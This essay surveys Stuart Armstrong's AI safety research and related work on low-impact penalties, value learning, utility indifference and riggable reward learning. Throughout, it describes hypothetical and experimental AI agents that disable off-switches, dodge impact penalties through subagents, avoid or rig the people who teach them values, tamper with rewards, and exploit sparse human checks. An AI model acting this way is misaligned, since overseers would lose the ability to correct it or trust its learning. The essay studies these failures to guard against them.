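In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) brought the problem into mainstream machine learning. They credited Armstrong's 2012 post with an informal version of it, but replaced the superintelligence with an office cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room. They expected side effects to be bad on average because people have already arranged the world roughly as they like it.

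"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposes penalising a robot for changing its environment, and shows how easily this goes wrong. If the penalty compares the environment with its original state, the robot will try to stop people from changing anything. Comparing it instead with what would have happened had the robot stood still works only if standing still is harmless, which it isn't for a robot carrying a heavy box. Penalising the robot's control over its surroundings has other problems. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit of control, and the robot might smash a vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

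Researchers could now test such penalties on simple agents. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) separated the choice of baseline, the world to compare with, from the choice of how to measure the difference. Earlier proposals had combined the two. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, a world without the AI, became one kind of "inaction baseline". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) still groups their paper with later work that penalises departures from a baseline.

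To measure the difference, Krakovna and colleagues calculated how many situations the agent could no longer reach:

d = (1/|𝒮|) Σ max(R(s′; *x*) − R(s; *x*), 0).

Here R(s; *x*) is how easily the agent can get from its present state s to state *x*, s′ is the baseline state, and |𝒮| is the number of possible states. In an example with invented numbers, pushing a box to the right makes 5 of 100 states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.05, while pushing it into a corner makes 40 unreachable, for a penalty of 0.40. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline, gave the maximum penalty whether the agent broke one vase or a hundred.

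They tested the penalties in small grid worlds. The table gives the results for the version of relative reachability that also counts how long it takes to reach each state.

| Test | Desired behaviour | Compared with the starting state | Compared with never acting | Compared with skipping only the last action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Leave a dish that a customer is about to eat | Failed | Passed | Passed |
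| Vase | Take a vase off a conveyor belt and leave it off | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Box | Move a box without wedging it in a corner | Passed | Passed | Passed |

The vase test is a small example of what Yudkowsky predicted in 2012. In the baseline, where the agent never acts, the vase reaches the end of the belt and breaks. The agent took the vase off, collected its reward and then put it back, because it was penalized for the difference between the baseline and a world with an intact vase. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, since the agent is penalized for each change only once.

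Krakovna and colleagues illustrated a weakness of this "stepwise" baseline with an AI driving along a winding road. If the AI does nothing, the car crashes, so it incurs no penalty for spilling coffee on the seats. Their method also required a perfect model of the environment and calculated reachability between every pair of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds.

### Keeping options open

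Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and penalises it for changing how well it could achieve them:

R_AUP(s, *a*) = R(s, *a*) − λ × Σ |Q_i(s, *a*) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

R is the reward for the agent's actual task. Q_i(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could expect to earn on extra goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose the agent could earn 10, 8 and 6 on three extra goals after doing nothing, but 7, 8 and 3 after breaking a vase. The penalty is 6/24, or 0.25. With λ at 0.67, the researchers' default, breaking the vase reduces the agent's reward by about 0.17.

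Armstrong and Levinstein had also suggested comparing the two futures with a large collection of utility functions, but they hoped to include something close to human values. Turner and colleagues generated the extra goals at random, and in one of their grid worlds five were enough. Their explanation was that different goals often depend on the same things. Breaking a factory's machines interferes with almost anything someone might want to make there, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue random goals will often protect its ability to pursue the goal its designers meant to give it.

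The penalty covers increases in ability as well as decreases. If it covered only decreases, an agent about to be shut down could disable its off-switch without penalty, since it would be able to do more than if it had waited. The simplest version of the method disabled the switch anyway. It compared disabling the switch with waiting only one step ahead, so the penalty for staying on permanently was 1 instead of the 250 that a full comparison with shutdown would have given. Looking further ahead corrects this but requires a model of what will happen.

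*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. An agent earns reward for creating or removing certain cells, and the researchers separately measure the damage it does to green cells unrelated to its task. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested their method in SafeLife with a single, automatically generated extra goal. The table compares the resulting agent with one that had no penalty.

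| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells in a quiet world | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create cells in a quiet world with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove cells in a quiet world | About 75% | About the same |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

The benefit varied even within the easiest task, where just over half of the side effects remained in a separate series of runs with the same settings. Raising λ made the agent more cautious, and beyond a certain point the agent stopped moving.

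These experiments show that a safe range for the weight λ can exist, which Armstrong and Levinstein had doubted in some cases. But their doubts were about an AI whose success alone would be news, and SafeLife agents can't make news or take over the world. If researchers set λ too low in the game, they lose some green cells and can try again.

A superintelligence could also evade the penalty by building a subagent, a second AI that takes power while keeping the first one's own abilities at their old level. The penalty depends only on the first AI's abilities, so the subagent's power would incur none. Turner accepted that a very capable agent could get round his random goals in roughly this way. He tried penalising the agent for becoming better at its own task instead, on the view that gaining power is the main way such an AI would do harm. Krakovna objected that an AI that designs viruses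 could accidentally release one that kills most life on Earth, and would incur no penalty because the release wouldn't make it any better at designing viruses. It would be penalised for reading a biology textbook, which would improve its designs.

More broadly, Christiano doubted whether low impact is the right aim. He expected people to need AI's help coping with a world that AI is already changing quickly, for example to negotiate agreements or improve institutions, and such help is meant to have large effects. He thought low impact would matter most if everyone had agreed not to transform the world with AI and the remaining worry was doing so by accident, which he considered unlikely.

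### Side effects of language-model agents

Today's commercial agents can edit files, send messages and run programs, so they have many chances to change things nobody asked them to. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adapted Turner's penalty to these agents. Several overseers, which may be smaller language models or simple checks, score each action the agent proposes and a cautious alternative, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the total difference between the two sets of scores, and the overseers don't have to agree on what the agent should do.

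Overman and Bayati also adjust the weight automatically. After each action,

λ_new = λ_old + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is 1 if the action broke a rule and 0 if it did not, α is the rate of violations the operators will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If they accept 5%, each violation raises λ by 0.95η and each clean action lowers it by 0.05η. One violation therefore cancels out 19 clean actions, which keeps the long-run rate at about one in 20. In tests on software repair and text-based games, the rates came close to the chosen targets, and in the software test weaker overseers successfully restrained a stronger agent with bad aims.

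This replaces Armstrong and Levinstein's gradual lowering of the weight with a rule that has a mathematical guarantee. However, the rule adjusts in response to violations, and the guarantee applies to their average rate. That is reasonable when a violation is faulty code, but it would not help if the first violation were a takeover.

Penalties for specific harms can also work, though they can make agents less helpful. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) examines language-model agents on different teams that do each other favours, some of which damage the work of a team that is not present. A penalty for harming the absent team reduced the share of risky favours that did damage from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% compared with 77.5% without the penalty. This is a narrower tool than Armstrong wanted, because the researchers had to identify the harm before they could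 penalise it.

*HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether agents avoid a harm that their instructions never mention. An agent can spare animals in its path only by using extra fuel, so its choices show what it will give up to protect them. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most work on unrequested changes by language-model agents has likewise tested finished systems, and less has tried to reduce such changes through training.

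Armstrong and Levinstein worried that many AIs with small individual impacts could together have a large one. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) takes up a related problem for groups of agents that come to depend on one another. It aims to protect a supervisor's ability to intervene as the group grows, whereas attainable utility preservation protects one agent's future options. It calls for proofs of when this is possible, and of when people cannot prevent the harmful effects without also losing the service they want.

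## Letting an AI learn its values without steering the lesson

A low-impact AI can keep whatever crude goal its builders gave it, because the penalty is supposed to limit the damage. Armstrong's third approach was value selection, in which an AI learns its values after it is built, from its programmers, other people or its surroundings. Children learn values roughly this way, and it gives programmers a chance to correct their mistakes. But an AI that acts while it learns must already have some values, and if it foresees that a lesson will change them, they give it a reason to interfere with the lesson.

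An AI could steer what it learns without using force. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) imagined an AI that learns by asking people questions. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they were tired, or use words that meant something slightly different to them. It could also choose its examples. Many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway train from a group toward one person, but would refuse to push someone in front of the train to stop it. An AI that wanted permission to sacrifice people would therefore ask about the lever. A more powerful AI could threaten people, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers.

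### Cake or death

Armstrong had worked out a small example in his 2012 LessWrong post *Cake, or death!*, named after a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An AI thinks it equally likely that cakes are good or that deaths are good. Each cake is worth 1 if cakes are good, and each death is worth 1 if deaths are good. The AI can bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can first ask its programmer which is right, with no penalty for asking, and the answer will remove its uncertainty.

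If the AI doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, since it values them at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and a cake at 0.5. Suppose it thinks the programmer is equally likely to answer "cake" or "death". If it asks, it will bake a cake after hearing "cake" and cause three deaths after hearing "death". It judges both outcomes by the values it holds before asking, so asking is worth the average of 0.5 and 1.5, which is 1. That is less than the 1.5 it gets by not asking, so it doesn't ask.

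The AI mistakenly uses its present values to score what it will do later, when it will have different values. If it uses the values it will have at the time, the cake is worth 1 and the three deaths are worth 3. Asking is then worth 2, so the AI asks.

Now suppose the AI has worked out that the programmer will say "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake, worth 1 by its future values. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided and cause three deaths, still worth 1.5. It therefore avoids the question and kills three people. Scoring by future values does not prevent this, and scoring by present values would make asking look even worse, because the cake would be worth only 0.5.

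A discussion under a later post compares this AI to a child who wants a cookie. He knows that his mother will say no, but he thinks that taking the cookie becomes wrong only once she has said it, so he takes it without asking.

Armstrong's remedy was a rule he called "conservation of expected correctness". Let P(C(*u*)) be the probability the AI gives to *u* being the correct utility function. For every action *a* and every *u*,

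E[P(C(*u*)) | *a*] = P(C(*u*)).

The AI must not expect any action to raise or lower this probability on average. It can still learn, because a question may move the probability from 0.5 to 0 or 1 as long as the AI thinks both results equally likely. But if it is sure that the answer will be "cake", it must already value only cakes, so it will bake one whether or not it asks.

| Answer the AI expects | How it scores its later actions | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
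|---|---|---|---|
| Either, with even odds | By its present values | 1 | 1.5 |
| Either, with even odds | By its future values | 2 | 1.5 |
| "Cake" | By its future values | 1 | 1.5 |
| "Cake" | By its future values, with expected correctness conserved | 1 | 1 |

A reader suggested that the problem came from Armstrong's definition of a possible world. Armstrong treated not asking as a separate world, in which the programmer gives no answer. The reader preferred to define a world by what would happen under each of the AI's possible choices. An AI that expects the answer "cake" then knows that it is in a world where the programmer would say "cake" if asked, and not asking doesn't change this. On this definition, the right values are a fact that the AI can discover but cannot change. A paper that Armstrong co-wrote in 2020 uses much the same idea.

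### News that mixes facts and values

In June 2014 Armstrong found a gap in his rule and described it in *Value learning ultrasophisticated cake or death*. In the 2015 paper's simpler version, the AI can make three of one thing or one of the other, and it will find out which is easy before it has to act. With even odds on cakes and deaths, it plans to make three of whichever is easy, for an expected value of 1.5. Then a reliable person tells it that the good thing is the hard one. It will now make one of the hard thing, worth 1, so by its own reckoning it would have done better to avoid this person.

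The rule does not prevent this, because the news leaves the odds at 50–50. It changes only what the AI should conclude from a further fact. If deaths turn out to be easy, for example, then cakes must be good. Armstrong therefore extended the rule to probabilities that depend on any fact *h*:

E[P(C(*u*) | *h*, *a*)] = P(C(*u*) | *h*).

An AI that knows it would be told that the good thing is the hard one must plan as if it had already been told, so it gains nothing by avoiding being told.

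Some readers asked why the AI would avoid bad news about its values, since bad news about an investment may make a person unhappy but doesn't make them poorer. The objection is correct for an agent with fixed values. But the AI's values in the example change when it is told something, so it treats being told differently from knowing that it would be told. The extra rule is needed to make it treat the two the same.

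Armstrong published the 2015 paper at a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin, Texas. It defines motivated value selection as an agent manipulating the process that chooses its values, and gives two requirements for avoiding this. The agent must judge its future actions by its future values and obey the extended rule. It would then learn about values, as it learns about anything else, to make better decisions.

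Armstrong admitted that he did not know how to build such an agent. He also thought the extended rule, which covers every possible fact, might be too strict to be useful, and that designers might have to limit it to some facts. They might also want a young AI to seek out its values eagerly. But an AI that wants to become sure of its values has a reason to avoid anyone who might make it doubt them, which brings back part of the problem.

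### Paying an AI to change its mind

Armstrong's alternative, introduced in 2014 in *Proper value learning through indifference*, was to compensate the AI for each change to its values. He illustrated it with an example about charity. You give £10 a day to a charity that fights malaria, and I want you to give it to Oxfam instead, which you think does a tenth as much good per pound. If I give the malaria charity £9 a day in return, you lose nothing by switching, because you value your £10 to Oxfam as much as the missing £1. In the same way, builders could give an AI extra utility to make up for what it loses by accepting new values.

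Suppose the AI has utility function *u*, and a signal tells it to change to *v*. A random device almost always lets the signal through but has a tiny chance of blocking it for good. Write *u*→*v* for the change and *u*→*u* for the blocked signal. The AI maximises an overall score *U*, which starts as *u* plus a constant *C* left over from earlier changes. When the signal arrives, it becomes

*U* = *v* − E(*v* | *u*→*v*) + E(*u* | *u*→*u*) + *C*.

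The AI loses what it expects to gain from its new values and receives what it would have expected from its old ones. If an AI that values deaths expects to cause three, and its programmers change it to value cakes when it can bake only one, its expected score after the change is 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. Blocking the change would also give it 3. It also gains nothing by steering towards values that are easier to satisfy. If it arranged to value something it could make a million of, its expected score would be 1,000,000 − 1,000,000 + 3, which is still 3.

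The term for the new values is essential. Armstrong first considered subtracting the score the AI would get under its old values after the change. That fails if *v* is *u* minus 10. The AI would behave exactly as before, but its score would fall by 10, so it would resist the change. If *v* were *u* plus 10, the AI would sacrifice up to 10 points to cause the change.

Armstrong proved that an AI with the corrected formula maximises *u* before the change and *v* afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. In effect, it always plans as if its present values will last for ever. The formula applies utility indifference, his 2010 method, to a change of values instead of a shutdown.

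It also has some of the same drawbacks. An AI that values paperclips today and will value bridges tomorrow would use up all the steel in the country to make one more paperclip. It may also plan badly for its present values. If it can make five paperclips now or eight next week, it will wait for the eight, but by then it will no longer care about paperclips and will make none. Armstrong called the AI's disregard for its future values a feature of the design, because indifference requires it, but accepted that it might be undesirable.

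The AI also has no particular reason to maintain the equipment that changes its values, or to include it in other AIs it builds. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes a related failure with a shutdown button, where the timing of the payment matters as well as its size. If the payment equals what the AI would expect once it has reached the button, the AI may still take a route that avoids the button. The paper suggests paying what the AI would expect if it avoided shutdown.

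In the discussion of *Proper value learning through indifference*, a reader objected that the AI would also accept changes made by a saboteur or by accident. The reply was that only an approved procedure, such as a certain kind of conversation with certain people, would trigger the compensating reward. The AI would resist any other change because the change would lower *U*. This helps against outsiders, but not if the approved people are corrupt or mistaken. Armstrong had said in the post that the formula doesn't specify when values should change, and that an AI with stupid criteria will change them stupidly.

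A more basic objection was that the payments are unnecessary. On this view, people's wants are facts about the world that cause them to say certain things. An AI that understood this would see that a "yes" obtained by threats is poor evidence of what people want, just as a thermometer held over a candle is poor evidence of the weather. The opposing argument was that designers lack a good rule for learning moral facts. If the rule is that something is bad when a human says so, an AI could kill everyone, and no one would be left to say that this was bad. The objector replied that almost any practical system would infer the answer from what people would probably have said.

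The objector was probably right that a capable AI would make this inference, but the designers must also make it care about what people want rather than what they say. Another participant defended the compensatory rewards for this reason. Telling an immature AI which input its programmers control is much easier than defining their real intentions, and the rewards are meant to stop the AI from tampering with that input.

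### Rigging the answer

Similar problems arise in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot tries to maximise a person's reward but has to learn from the person what that reward is. *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* considers a robot that does not know whether to make a delivery to someone's home or office. Going to the office uses more energy, which the robot is penalised for, so if it defines the right destination as whatever the person says, it will try to make the person say "home". In *Cake or Death toy model for corrigibility*, the AI can ask one of a hundred people called Harry, who all say "cake", or one Gertrude, who says "death". Deaths are easier to produce, so the AI has a reason to look for Gertrude.

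Armstrong and three DeepMind co-authors, including Leike, gave these problems precise names in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). "Online" means the AI pursues its reward function while still learning it. In their main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

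Suppose the child knows that his mother will say "banker" and his father "doctor". The learning is then *riggable*, because he can choose his career by choosing whom to ask. If he knows only that his parents agree, the learning is *uninfluenceable*, because his choice of parent can't change the answer. In an intermediate case, each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The learning is then *unriggable*, because the odds are even whichever parent he asks, so he can't steer the result toward either career. But he can still influence it, because when the parents disagree, his choice of parent decides his career.

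Conserving expected correctness makes learning unriggable, but a chess example shows why that is not enough. A coin toss decides whether the AI will play white or black, and the AI is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a button that reverses the reward, so that it is rewarded if its own side loses. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so pressing the button does not rig the learning. But the AI will press it, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning. The button leaves the overall odds the same but changes which reward goes with heads, which is the gap Armstrong had found with mixed statements.

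Rigging can also make an AI do things that are worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose asking his mother takes 1 point from the child whichever career is right. He still asks her, because he gets 10 − 1 = 9 points, compared with 1 if he asks his father. But asking her lowers his reward both as a banker and as a doctor. Armstrong and his co-authors proved that every riggable process leads to this kind of certain loss under some relabelling of its rewards, and that no unriggable process does.

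They proposed a general remedy and illustrated it with an envelope. An AI told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes in the envelope an hour from now can write its own. It gains nothing by doing so if people instead tell it to maximise the function someone would have written had they never switched it on. The counterfactual oracle uses the same idea.

To test this, the researchers put a simulated agent on a grid of twelve squares with the two parents, a pile of money and a stethoscope. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1. The ordinary agent adopted the answer of the first parent it met. The counterfactual agent's correct reward was whatever the mother would have said if asked, and the table uses the same standard to calculate both agents' true rewards.

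| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent expected | What it really earned | What the counterfactual agent earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both "banker" or both "doctor", with even odds | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent already knew what the mother would say, but it walked to her anyway because banking would fully count only once it heard her answer. In the second, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoided them and took the money while banking still counted for half, much like the AI that expects to hear "cake". In the third, it asked the father because he was nearer, and it earned nothing from its career when the mother would have disagreed.

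The agents knew the exact probabilities and had only a few moves available, so the experiment illustrates the theory but doesn't show how a large model would behave. The remedy also has a serious drawback. Armstrong and colleagues wrote that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. To make it uninfluenceable, people have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". But they wanted an AI to learn its values partly because they expected to get things wrong at the start.

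In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for a way to keep people in control. In their example, a robot is supposed to give wristbands to concertgoers who seem old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without. Humans check 1% of the guests, correct any mistakes and deduct 1 from the robot's reward for each. Two-thirds of the guests who look too young really are too young. Even for one of these guests, the robot's expected reward is about 0.99 if it gives a wristband and 0 if it refuses, so it gives everyone a wristband.

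One remedy, the same as in the envelope example, is to base the reward on whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. Another is to reward or penalise the robot for a drink only if a human has checked the guest. The robot cannot choose whom the humans check, so it does best by serving only people it believes are old enough. This leaves the decision with real people, but the robot gets feedback for only one guest in a hundred.

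In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues treated this kind of steering as one form of reward tampering, along with rewriting the program that calculates the reward. They drew diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. An AI can have a reason to influence something as a means to reward only if the arrows lead from one of the AI's decisions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a path does not prove that the AI has the motive. The researchers thought the learning agents of the time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously.

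That has changed. In 2026, Qi and colleagues trained a model to cheat, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. But the model seemed to seek reward only on the task at hand, so this is weak evidence for the motive in "Cake, or death!", where an AI avoids a lesson to keep its present values.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

Even an AI with no motive to steer its lessons has to work out people's values from what they do and say. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers the reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. Researchers usually assume that people act rationally apart from random mistakes, but human mistakes are often systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an AI could learn a person's goals and irrationality at the same time.

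They described a person as a pair (*p*, *R*). *R* is the reward function, and *p* is the planner, which turns goals into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The AI sees only the resulting behaviour, *p*(*R*). If a woman loses a game of chess, for example, several pairs explain every move she made.

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To win | Imperfectly |
| To lose | With the same imperfections, but always working against her goal |
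| To make exactly the moves she made | Perfectly |
| To avoid exactly the moves she made | As badly as possible |
| Nothing | She makes these moves whatever her goals are |

Watching more games doesn't help, because each explanation can account for those games too. An AI that acts on her behalf could therefore serve her badly. Whatever it does, she might have a reward function under which its result falls short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

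Scientists usually choose the simplest of rival explanations, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. Suppose the simplest explanation of the woman's behaviour takes 10,000 bits. Any explanation must reproduce her behaviour, and a short extra program can turn that behaviour into the explanation "she wants to make exactly these moves". If the extra program takes 100 bits, this empty explanation takes at most 10,100 bits. Reversing both her goal and her planner also adds only a few bits, so "she wants to lose" is about as simple as "she wants to win".

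Armstrong and Mindermann also argued for the conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complex than the empty ones. There is good reason to expect this, because a reasonable explanation has to say how strongly each bias affects the person, and people from different cultures, or even the same person on different days, disagree about what is rational. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the reasonable explanation is a single character. They ruled this out by assuming a reasonable language, although there is no agreed definition of one.

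People nevertheless judge each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake. For example, most people assume that someone who sits down to play chess and looks upset after losing wanted to win. An AI needs assumptions like these and cannot get them from observation alone.

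Language models seem to have picked up many of these assumptions from human writing, so they will usually give the ordinary explanation of a lost game. This makes the problem less pressing in practice but doesn't refute the result. Speaking and writing are also behaviour, and an AI that takes "I wanted to win" as evidence of a wish to win is assuming that people mostly say what they mean. The designers still have to decide when that assumption holds, for example whether it holds for an addict who says he wants another drink.

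The result also makes manipulation harder to define. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann described manipulation as pushing people into situations where they act badly by the standard of their own reward function. If an AI has an incorrect model of that reward function, it may manipulate people while classifying its actions as help.

### Combining and extending values

In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for building a person's utility function out of smaller pieces. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, a response on LessWrong, describes the pieces as "partial preferences". Each is a simple judgement that A is better than B, together with the person's mental picture of the situation. Some preferences are about other preferences, as when a man prefers cake to fruit but wishes he cared less about sweet things. The agenda would sort preferences by level and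 combine them from the top down, revising the procedure after each level, to produce a utility function over whole histories of the world.

This approach builds on the conclusion that somebody has to supply assumptions, because its method for combining preferences is itself a set of them. If the man's wish about sweet things takes priority over his immediate preference, the AI will offer him fruit; otherwise it will offer him cake. His behaviour doesn't show which should take priority. The result might also depend on which of his preferences the procedure happened to collect first.

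Armstrong's later work on value extrapolation dealt with how to apply values that people formed in familiar circumstances to new ones. *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, introduces the broader problem of extending any concept sensibly when circumstances change. For example, an AI that learned about mass from Newton's physics may then discover relativity, or one that learned to recognise hot dogs may see a new combination of sausage and bread. The 2012 oracle paper had raised the same problem about the concept of time.

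Concepts such as harm and consent raise the same difficulty. An AI could learn from thousands of ordinary cases that it must not harm people, and then have to decide whether it may delete a detailed simulation of a person. The ordinary cases fit both a rule that protects only bodies and a rule that protects minds of any kind, just as green emeralds fit both "green" and "grue". More ordinary cases would not distinguish between the two rules. An AI that noticed this could ask people which one they meant, provided it did not already prefer one of the answers.

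## How the posts and the papers are related

Armstrong often published an idea more than once, whether on LessWrong, on a second forum, as a preprint (a paper put online without waiting for a journal) or in print. The order varied. The oracle article predates the LessWrong posts that build on it, while low impact and value selection began as posts and later became papers.

| Idea | First dated version | Later versions | Peer review |
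|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle AI | Journal article, cited as a 2011 work | Accepted 24 May 2012, online 6 June, in print November; companion chapter 2013 | The article passed it |
| Low impact | LessWrong post, early 2012 | Posts of February 2013, November 2013 and April 2015; paper dated 2015, preprint May 2017 | No refereed version known |
| Value selection | LessWrong post, 2012 | Posts of June 2014; workshop paper 2015 | A conference workshop accepted it |
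| Counterfactual oracle | Suggestion in the oracle chapter | Preprint of 15 November 2017; fifth version 5 June 2018 | No refereed version known |

### The oracle article

Armstrong's companion chapter in a 2013 volume edited by Vincent Müller, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, lists the longer article, *Thinking inside the box*, as a 2011 work "accepted by Minds and Machines". Oxford's online repository gives the acceptance date as 24 May 2012. Both could be right if the journal first accepted the article subject to revision. Or Armstrong may have updated the entry before the chapter came out without changing the year. The chapter cites nothing later than 2011, so the article very probably existed in some form by then.

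The article changed a little before publication. Its title went from "using and controlling" an oracle to "controlling and using" one. Oxford's repository record, dated March 2017, still shows the old title and an older abstract, which differs from the published one only in small matters of wording. The article's acknowledgements share eleven names with the chapter's and add two, Jake Nebel and Owain Evans, which suggests that more people had read the article by the time it was published.

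A more important difference is that the chapter makes a stronger claim about the safety of oracles than the article does. In the chapter's abstract, which appears under his name alone, Armstrong describes oracles as "still strictly safer than general AIs". Both versions of the article's abstract claim only that an oracle "might be safer" than an unrestricted AI.

LessWrong readers could see the article before it was published. In his post *Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI*, Armstrong linked to a draft on Sandberg's website, and one reader complimented him on his "new paper". No earlier LessWrong draft of the article is known. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong adapted proxies for human survival to measure impact, crediting the proxies to "our Oracle AI article". Another LessWrong post, dated 28 February 2012, links to that post, so he was probably citing the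 article about three months before its formal acceptance.

That date is not certain, because people can edit old posts. A list of LessWrong research dated October 2012 links to a post that Armstrong wrote in November 2013, so somebody must have added the link afterwards. The first line of "The mathematics of reduced impact" mentions an index of Armstrong's ideas, apparently one that he posted in March 2015. Somebody could also have added the February 2012 link later, though there is no sign of it.

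### A joke and its scholarly version

"Why safe Oracle AI is easier than safe general AI" presents the chapter's argument about Hitler and Gandhi as a comic dialogue. A television moderator asks both men what they would want from a superintelligence that could act freely. Each begins a list of demands and trails off into dozens of repetitions of "and". When the moderator asks about an oracle instead, they say in unison that it should stay in the box and answer questions accurately.

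In the chapter, Kolmogorov complexity does the work of all those "ands". It is unclear which version Armstrong wrote first.

The dialogue drew objections that the chapter does not discuss. One reader pointed out that Hitler and Gandhi could just as well have agreed on an AI that obeyed their commands. Armstrong replied that such an AI would be no harder to define than an oracle, but it wouldn't be safe. A safe version would have to follow the intention behind each command, even in unusual cases, which he thought only a friendly AI could do.

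Another reader imagined asking an oracle how to minimize future human deaths. The oracle recommends inserting a certain gene into your DNA. A gene that quickly killed everyone and prevented further births would be an accurate answer, since people who are never born can't die. Armstrong agreed that accuracy was a challenge and referred the reader to the article.

The post was unpopular, which surprised Armstrong because in his experience metaphorical posts got more votes than technical ones. One reader suspected that people had voted it down because it repeated a disputed claim without answering the arguments against it.

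In the same discussion, Armstrong explained why he wanted an oracle. He thought people had little chance of working out how to build a Friendly AI before somebody built a dangerous one. He found it more plausible that they could build a safe oracle first and use it to help design the Friendly AI, partly because people are much better at correcting errors than at preventing them. The chapter leaves this plan out. Sotala complained that the papers on oracles discussed only whether containment was feasible. In this case, Armstrong gave the missing part of the argument in a comment thread.

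### How the low-impact posts became a paper

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* draws on more than three years of posts. Its comparison of worlds with and without the AI dates from 2012, and its search for traces in the distant future dates from November 2013. The paper revises that search by randomly sampling the future, a phrase that appears in the title of a March 2014 post. The example of two AIs aiming a laser comes from the April 2015 post *High impact from low impact*, whose title the paper reuses as a section heading.

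Readers would have trouble reconstructing this history from the paper. Its footnotes link to seven LessWrong posts, but these deal with side issues such as "grue" and how to make several AIs indifferent to one another. The 2012 post, the two 2013 posts and "High impact from low impact" appear in neither the footnotes nor the thirteen references.

The footnotes help to date the paper, whose title page gives only the year 2015. The latest datable post it cites appeared on 6 July 2015, so Armstrong and Levinstein must have finished this version after that. They put it on a preprint server in May 2017.

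The AI Alignment Forum dates Armstrong's announcement, a one-line post titled *Paper on reduced impact ideas* with a link to a PDF, to 23 May 2017. But a 2025 copy of the post labels Kosoy's reply as ten years old, so she must have written it in about 2015, two years before the post's listed date. Most likely, Armstrong shared the PDF in 2015 and the post acquired a new date later, perhaps when he put the paper on the preprint server. The forum's date is therefore poor evidence of when people first read the paper.

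The low-impact paper's references stop in 2015, before the publication of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared in 2016 and credited Armstrong's 2012 post. If the low-impact paper dated from 2017, it would look like a response to the wider interest in side effects, and it would be odd that it doesn't mention *Concrete Problems*, the best-known paper on the subject.

The paper has no known journal or conference version, so it seems never to have passed peer review. Some of its mistakes suggest that nobody edited it closely. The most serious is the measure of impact that works backwards as a penalty, which a careful referee would probably have noticed. There are also typos, such as "doesn not".

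### What the paper added and what it lost

The 2012 post is informal. Its proposed measurements include the number of funny cat pictures viewed per minute, and its list of ways to compare two probability distributions ends with the "sexiness of the graph". Armstrong's *Reduced impact AI*, from November 2013, asked whether "Super-God" could detect that God had existed, and promised a drawing of "unsurpassable elegance". The paper uses the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotation of Io, one of Jupiter's moons, as its measurements, and has its own diagram. Some of the humour survives in a footnote about whether the human who might answer in the AI's place should be about to die or sworn to eternal silence, so as never to talk about it.

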